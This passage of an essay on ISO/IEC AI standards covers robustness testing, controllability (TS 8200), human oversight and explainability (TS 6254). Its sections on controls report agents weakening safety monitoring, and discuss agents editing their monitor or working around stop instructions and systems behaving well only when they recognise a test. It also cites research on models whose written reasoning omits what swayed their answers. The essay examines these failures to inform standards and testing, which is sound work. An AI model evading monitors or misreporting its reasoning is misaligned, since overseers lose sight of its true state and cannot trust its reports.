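Part 3 has been slow. In October 2024 Filip reported that the group had cancelled two project meetings because experts had not contributed enough, and he asked for more engagement. The project had by then moved to a 36-month timetable, with a limit of 21 August 2026 for publication. (His slides mistakenly give it Part 2's title, on formal methods. ISO/IEC lists it as a methodology for statistical methods.)

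The revised plan allowed until August 2025 for a draft international standard, but ISO/IEC did not register one until 2 December. The latest stage ISO/IEC records is the close of voting on 28 April 2026. This left the group less than four months to deal with comments and publish on time.

The draft of ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025) that went to the vote separates robustness within the intended domain from robustness outside it, though the text could still change. For example, a speech recogniser for the German of Germany should cope with a poor microphone. Its developer might also want to know how it handles Austrian German, even though nobody designed it for that.

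The basic test measures how far performance drops under the changed conditions and compares the drop with a threshold set beforehand. If the drop is below the threshold, the developer "shall" consider the system robust in that respect. The draft sets no general threshold. The developer has to choose one that suits the task and context, and justify it in writing. Developers who set no threshold at the start of a project can choose one during development, after seeing the system's baseline performance. There are good practical reasons for this, but it allows a company to measure first and then pick a target it expects to meet.

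The draft acknowledges that statistical methods can explore a wide range of inputs and find counterexamples, but do not give the guarantees of a formal proof. It is less careful in one passage that treats consistently confident predictions as a sign of robustness, since adversarial examples often make a network confidently wrong.

Preliminary work is also under way on a Part 5, which would consider whether the methodology applies to other AI algorithms. ISO/IEC received the proposal in May 2024. Filip hoped to put it to a ballot that October, but by the end of the plenary he had marked it "needs more work".

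Filip listed robustness beyond neural networks among the gaps that month. The gap clearly includes systems that follow hand-written rules, and arguably AI agents that combine a neural network with a web browser, a memory and other software. A proof about the network alone would not show what happens when the browser returns a misleading page.

### Why a robust system can have the wrong goal

A robustness test compares what a system does under changed conditions with what it did before, or with an answer the developer supplied. Neither comparison shows what the system is trying to achieve.

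A delivery robot trained in buildings where the parcel room is always next to the exit may learn to head for the exit, because in training this works as well as heading for the parcel room. Suppose its developer then dims the lights, adds noise to the camera image and moves the furniture, and the robot still reaches the right place every time. She might even prove that no small change to the image alters its route. But in a building with the parcel room upstairs, the robot will go just as reliably to the exit. Its robustness makes the problem worse, because it pursues the wrong goal competently under varied conditions.

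Some of the tests in the series could catch this. A relevance check might show that the robot responds to exit signs and ignores parcels. The draft of Part 3 would let the developer test the robot outside its intended domain, in buildings with a different layout. A reachability property could require the robot to end up in the parcel room. But for each test, the developer has to suspect the problem or at least be able to state the right outcome. The right outcome is easy to state for a parcel robot but much harder to state for an AI agent instructed to run a company's research.

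Proofs about small input changes are weaker still against a system that behaves well because it recognises a test. Deployment may differ from the test in many ways at once, so a developer could have a valid proof for the inputs around every case she examined and still be wrong about how the system will behave in use.

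## Controllability and explainability: Technical Specifications 8200 and 6254

In 2019 Filip told ISO's magazine that he worried about decisions a human should have checked, and he blamed "the lack of transparency". His remark links controllability and explainability, which WG 3 later covered in separate specifications. To stop a bad decision, a person needs a way to intervene, which is the subject of TS 8200. She also has to notice that the decision needs checking, and for that she may need an explanation, which is the subject of TS 6254.

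How much explanation a person needs to step in depends on the failure. A passenger who sees an automated car drifting towards a ditch can grab the wheel without knowing why it drifted. A bank clerk looking at a wrongly refused loan may not notice the mistake, because wrong refusals look much like right ones. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) notes that controllability can be important for systems whose techniques "cannot provide full explainability or verifiable behaviours". Control then partly makes up for the missing explanation, but much less well for the loan than for the car.

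### What TS 8200 means by control

TS 8200, edited by Xiaoqi Cao, is a framework for building AI systems in which someone can intervene. The project began in August 2021. Countries voted on the final draft between December 2023 and February 2024, and ISO/IEC published it that April.

The specification uses "control" as engineers do, to mean comparing a system's output with the expected output and correcting it when they differ. Whoever does this is the controller, an authorised human or "another external agent", which could be a second piece of software. A system is controllable if it meets two conditions:

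- it can show its state to the controller well enough for the controller to act
- it can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, which move it into another state

A state is a stage of operation, such as "driving" or "parked". ISO/IEC recommends that designers choose states that are meaningful to the business, last long enough to test, are visible to qualified people through logs or similar tools, and can be entered by a defined set of operations. A safe state does not involve or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state, including any uncertain one, is unsafe. This rule is sensibly cautious because it requires the developer to show that a state is safe.

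### A handover from a car to its driver

This invented example applies the main parts of the framework to one handover. A car is driving itself along a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) while the driver reads a book. The car's camera detects roadworks 250 metres ahead that its software can't handle.

Observation comes first. The car has to detect the roadworks, and the driver has to be able to see that the car is still driving itself. A small icon on the dashboard might satisfy an engineer but would do little for a driver who is absorbed in a book.

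The car then moves from "driving itself" to "asking the driver to take over". TS 8200 calls this a state transition. It happens when a condition is met (here, the car detects the roadworks) or when a controller intervenes. The driver could also have started it by taking the wheel.

The handover transfers control points, the parts of the system through which someone can control it. In a car these include the steering wheel and the pedals. One controller releases them, which the specification calls disengagement, and another takes them over, which it calls engagement. Engagement can include a confirmation, so the car might wait until it detects both hands on the wheel. The driver can also take only some of the control points, such as the steering, while the car keeps managing its speed.

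TS 8200 defines control so that the driver has it once she has taken over the control points, even if she hasn't turned the wheel yet. The danger is that the car gives up control before she has taken over. A handover should therefore be what TS 8200 calls an atomic operation, which is guaranteed either to happen completely or not to happen at all.

ISO/IEC notes that uncertainty can exist on both sides of a handover. The car may be unable to detect whether the driver is awake, and the driver may not know whether the car is still braking. Since uncertain states count as unsafe, a car that gets no clear response should not operate as if the driver is in control. It could slow down and stop on the hard shoulder.

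Control takes time, space and energy, and it affects the surroundings. Suppose this driver needs 10 seconds to put down her book and take over safely. At 30 metres per second the car reaches the roadworks in 8.3 seconds, which is too soon. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared to 20 metres per second, the braking takes 3.3 seconds and 83 metres. It covers the remaining 167 metres in another 8.3 seconds, so the driver gets 11.7 seconds. But the car has to slow sharply in front of motorway traffic. A designer might prefer to get the location of roadworks from a map and ask the driver to take over a kilometre earlier.

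TS 8200 divides testing, the last part of the framework, into verification and validation. Verification would check that the car meets its specification, for example that the steering responds within a set time of the driver's grip. Validation would check that the handover works for the drivers who need it, including those who are tired or have never done it before. TS 8200 also provides for retrospective validation, which for a car could mean studying handovers on real roads. Two annexes give examples of how to document the results.

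### When a system can reach its own controls

The car in this example may fail to hand over control, but it cannot remove the brake pedal. An AI agent that writes and runs code may be able to change its controls, because they are software too. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported.

TS 8200 helps with this problem by treating a controllable system as two systems, one that does the AI work and an external one that controls it. A developer who took this literally would put the monitor on a separate machine and give the agent no permission to change it.

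An agent and its monitor can appear as separate components on a diagram but run under the same account. The agent can then edit the monitor's settings, and the system fails the first condition for controllability because its controller no longer sees its true state. The framework correctly counts this as a failure, but somebody still has to discover it, usually by relying on the same monitor that the agent can edit.

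The definition of an "out of control state" has a related weakness. It describes an unsafe state in which the system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". The listed reasons are interrupted communication, "system defection" (presumably a defect), limited resources and security. The list is open-ended, so a developer could add interference by the system itself. However, "cannot" describes a broken radio link better than an agent that receives an instruction and works around it.

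Tests of the controls have the same limit if the tester only presses the stop button and confirms that the system stops, because this shows that the button works when nothing opposes it. A better test for an agent would give it a task that it could finish faster by disabling the button, along with an apparent chance to do so, and check whether it does. Nothing in TS 8200's scope rules out such a test, but the framework's vocabulary of states, interfaces and handovers doesn't lead a developer towards it.

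### "Controllability + human"

TS 8200 deliberately leaves open who or what does the controlling. ISO/IEC 42105, a planned full standard on human oversight, specifies that the controller is a human. In his October 2024 report, Filip described the project as "Controllability + human", built from the bottom up on the technical terms of TS 8200. He paired it with a top-down proposal on what oversight means for an organisation's governance and management, which he marked as needing more work.

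The scope of ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) defines oversight as human control and monitoring of AI systems, and states that the document extends TS 8200. The extension is necessary because oversight requires more than a working control. Our motorway driver could be asleep at a working steering wheel. A clerk with the power to overturn loan decisions could have only 20 seconds per case, or a manager who dislikes overturned decisions.

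The project is late. Filip's plan called for a draft international standard by the end of February 2025 and publication by 31 March 2026, with a final limit of August 2026. ISO/IEC opened the committee draft ballot in December 2024 but did not open the draft standard ballot until 24 November 2025, almost nine months behind plan. Germany's public enquiry on the draft standard closed on 16 February 2026. DIN, the German standards body, still lists ISO/IEC's text as a draft, so WG 3 has probably missed the August limit as well.

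Although 42105 is a full standard, it will offer guidance rather than requirements. Companies that want requirements may look instead to a European draft, prEN 18229-3. According to CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft covers both requirements and guidance on human oversight, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

### Who needs an explanation, and when

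ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), or TS 6254, defines explainability by its audience. A system has this property if it enables "a given human audience" to understand the reasons for its behaviour. The same system could therefore be explainable to its developer and baffling to the person it turns down. (A separate document, ISO/IEC 12792, deals with transparency, the wider matter of giving people appropriate information about a system.)

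The audiences include users, developers, auditors, regulators and the companies that supply data, platforms or finished products. They also include the "AI subject", such as a patient whose scan a hospital's software analyzes.

TS 6254 characterises what each audience needs by properties such as its expertise and how complete or deep the explanation should be. It groups the methods into four main families:

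- empirical analysis, such as studying errors or removing part of a system to see what changes
- post hoc methods, which people apply to a finished model
- inherently interpretable components, such as models that people can read
- methods that depend on the architecture or task, such as having a system produce a rationale alongside its answer

The objectives in the table below come from the introduction to TS 6254 and the methods from its list, but the pairings are illustrative.

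| Audience | Objective | A method that could help | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find and fix bugs | Error analysis | Design and development |
| User | Decide how far to rely on the system | Post hoc explanation of one result | Operation and monitoring |
| Service provider | Show compliance with the law | A model that an auditor can read | Verification and validation |

In the last row, the auditor reads the model during validation, but the company must choose a readable model at the design stage because nobody can add readability at the end. TS 6254 covers a system from inception to retirement. For development, validation and deployment, it treats explanation both as a component that needs its own work and as an aid to the rest of the work.

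### Reading a model and probing one

Two invented banks show the difference between a model that is interpretable by design and a method applied after training. The first bank uses a points system. An applicant gets two points for every €10,000 of income and loses three for each missed payment, and the bank lends to anyone with at least five points. An applicant who earns €40,000 and has missed two payments scores 8 − 6 = 2, so the bank refuses her. With one missed payment, she would have scored 5 and got the loan. The clerk can work out the score on paper and be sure that it is the real reason for the refusal.

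The second bank uses an opaque model with 30 inputs. Unknown to the bank, the model refuses anyone with two missed payments and anyone from a certain district. The same applicant meets both conditions. The bank's explanation tool changes one input at a time and checks whether the decision changes. When it removes the missed payments, the model still refuses her because of the district. When it restores them and changes the district, the model still refuses her because of the payments. The tool therefore reports that neither input affected the decision.

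Changing two inputs at once would solve this case but would require testing 435 pairs. Testing every combination of the 30 inputs would take over a billion trials. Shapley values, a popular alternative, average the effect of each input over all the orders in which the inputs could change. When the applicant is compared with someone who has neither problem, this method assigns half the responsibility to her payments and half to her district. But it gives the same answer for a model that refuses only people with both problems. The difference matters to the applicant, because under that model clearing her payment record would get her the loan.

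The points system is clearly better here, and a bank that can use one without losing much accuracy probably should. But no existing points system can write a letter or recognise a face, so for such tasks developers mostly have to probe the model. Publishing the model's parameters would not make it interpretable either. According to a note in ISO/IEC's draft of March 2025, a structure of millions of parameters is not usually an intelligible way to represent a decision process.

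### An urgent specification that took four years

TS 6254 was meant to be produced quickly. In 2021, Lewis and colleagues used explainability as their example of an urgent subject suited to a technical specification, which needs only one round of approval.

The plan was to publish the specification by 30 December 2023, with a limit of 11 February 2024. The group then obtained a nine-month extension, to 10 November 2024. In October 2024 Filip reported "strong consensus" on the comments but said that working them into the text was complex, and editorial problems were holding up the final ballot. ISO/IEC published the specification in September 2025, about 20 months after the original target and ten months after the extended limit.

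The delay weakens the case for choosing the lighter document type, since most of the time went on drafting and editing rather than on votes. The final text is also undemanding for an urgent document. Its introduction offers "practical guidance" and a "non-exhaustive taxonomy" of approaches for complying with regulations. Such a long catalogue is useful to an engineer choosing a method, but it would be hard to fail an audit against it. Under the three-year rule, SC 42 has to decide around April 2027 whether to turn TS 8200 into a full standard, and around September 2028 whether to do the same with TS 6254.

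### Whether the explanations are true

The March 2025 draft of TS 6254 distinguishes a rationale from a justification and allows an explanation to express either one. A rationale is the information on which the system based its decision. A justification is information sufficient to reach the same decision, whether or not the system used it. If the second bank's model had refused the applicant only because of her district, "you missed two payments" could still be a justification under the bank's lending policy.

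This is lenient toward systems that explain themselves in words. Language models have learned from human writing what a good reason sounds like, so they can produce a justification for almost anything. One of the draft's own objectives, making sure that a decision "was taken for the right reasons", requires a rationale.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested how often models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, which is good evidence that the hint made the difference, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%.

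The rate was lower on the harder of the two question sets, by 44% for Claude and 32% for R1 in relative terms, so harder questions did not seem to force the models to show their real working. Both models are old now, and the figures may well differ for current ones. The hints were also simple enough to use without writing anything down, so the results probably apply less to long tasks in which the model needs its notes.

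In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one. That description correctly justifies the answer but doesn't explain how the model reached it.

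The draft of TS 6254 defines a measure called behavioural accuracy, which compares the outcome an explanation leads to with the decision the system made. On a single question, this measure would miss the problem that Chen and colleagues found. A model that follows the professor's hint and then writes an argument for the same answer gets a perfect score, because the argument leads a reader to the answer the model gave. The mismatch appears only when a tester removes the hint and asks again, because the model then gives a different answer while the argument still leads to the old one.
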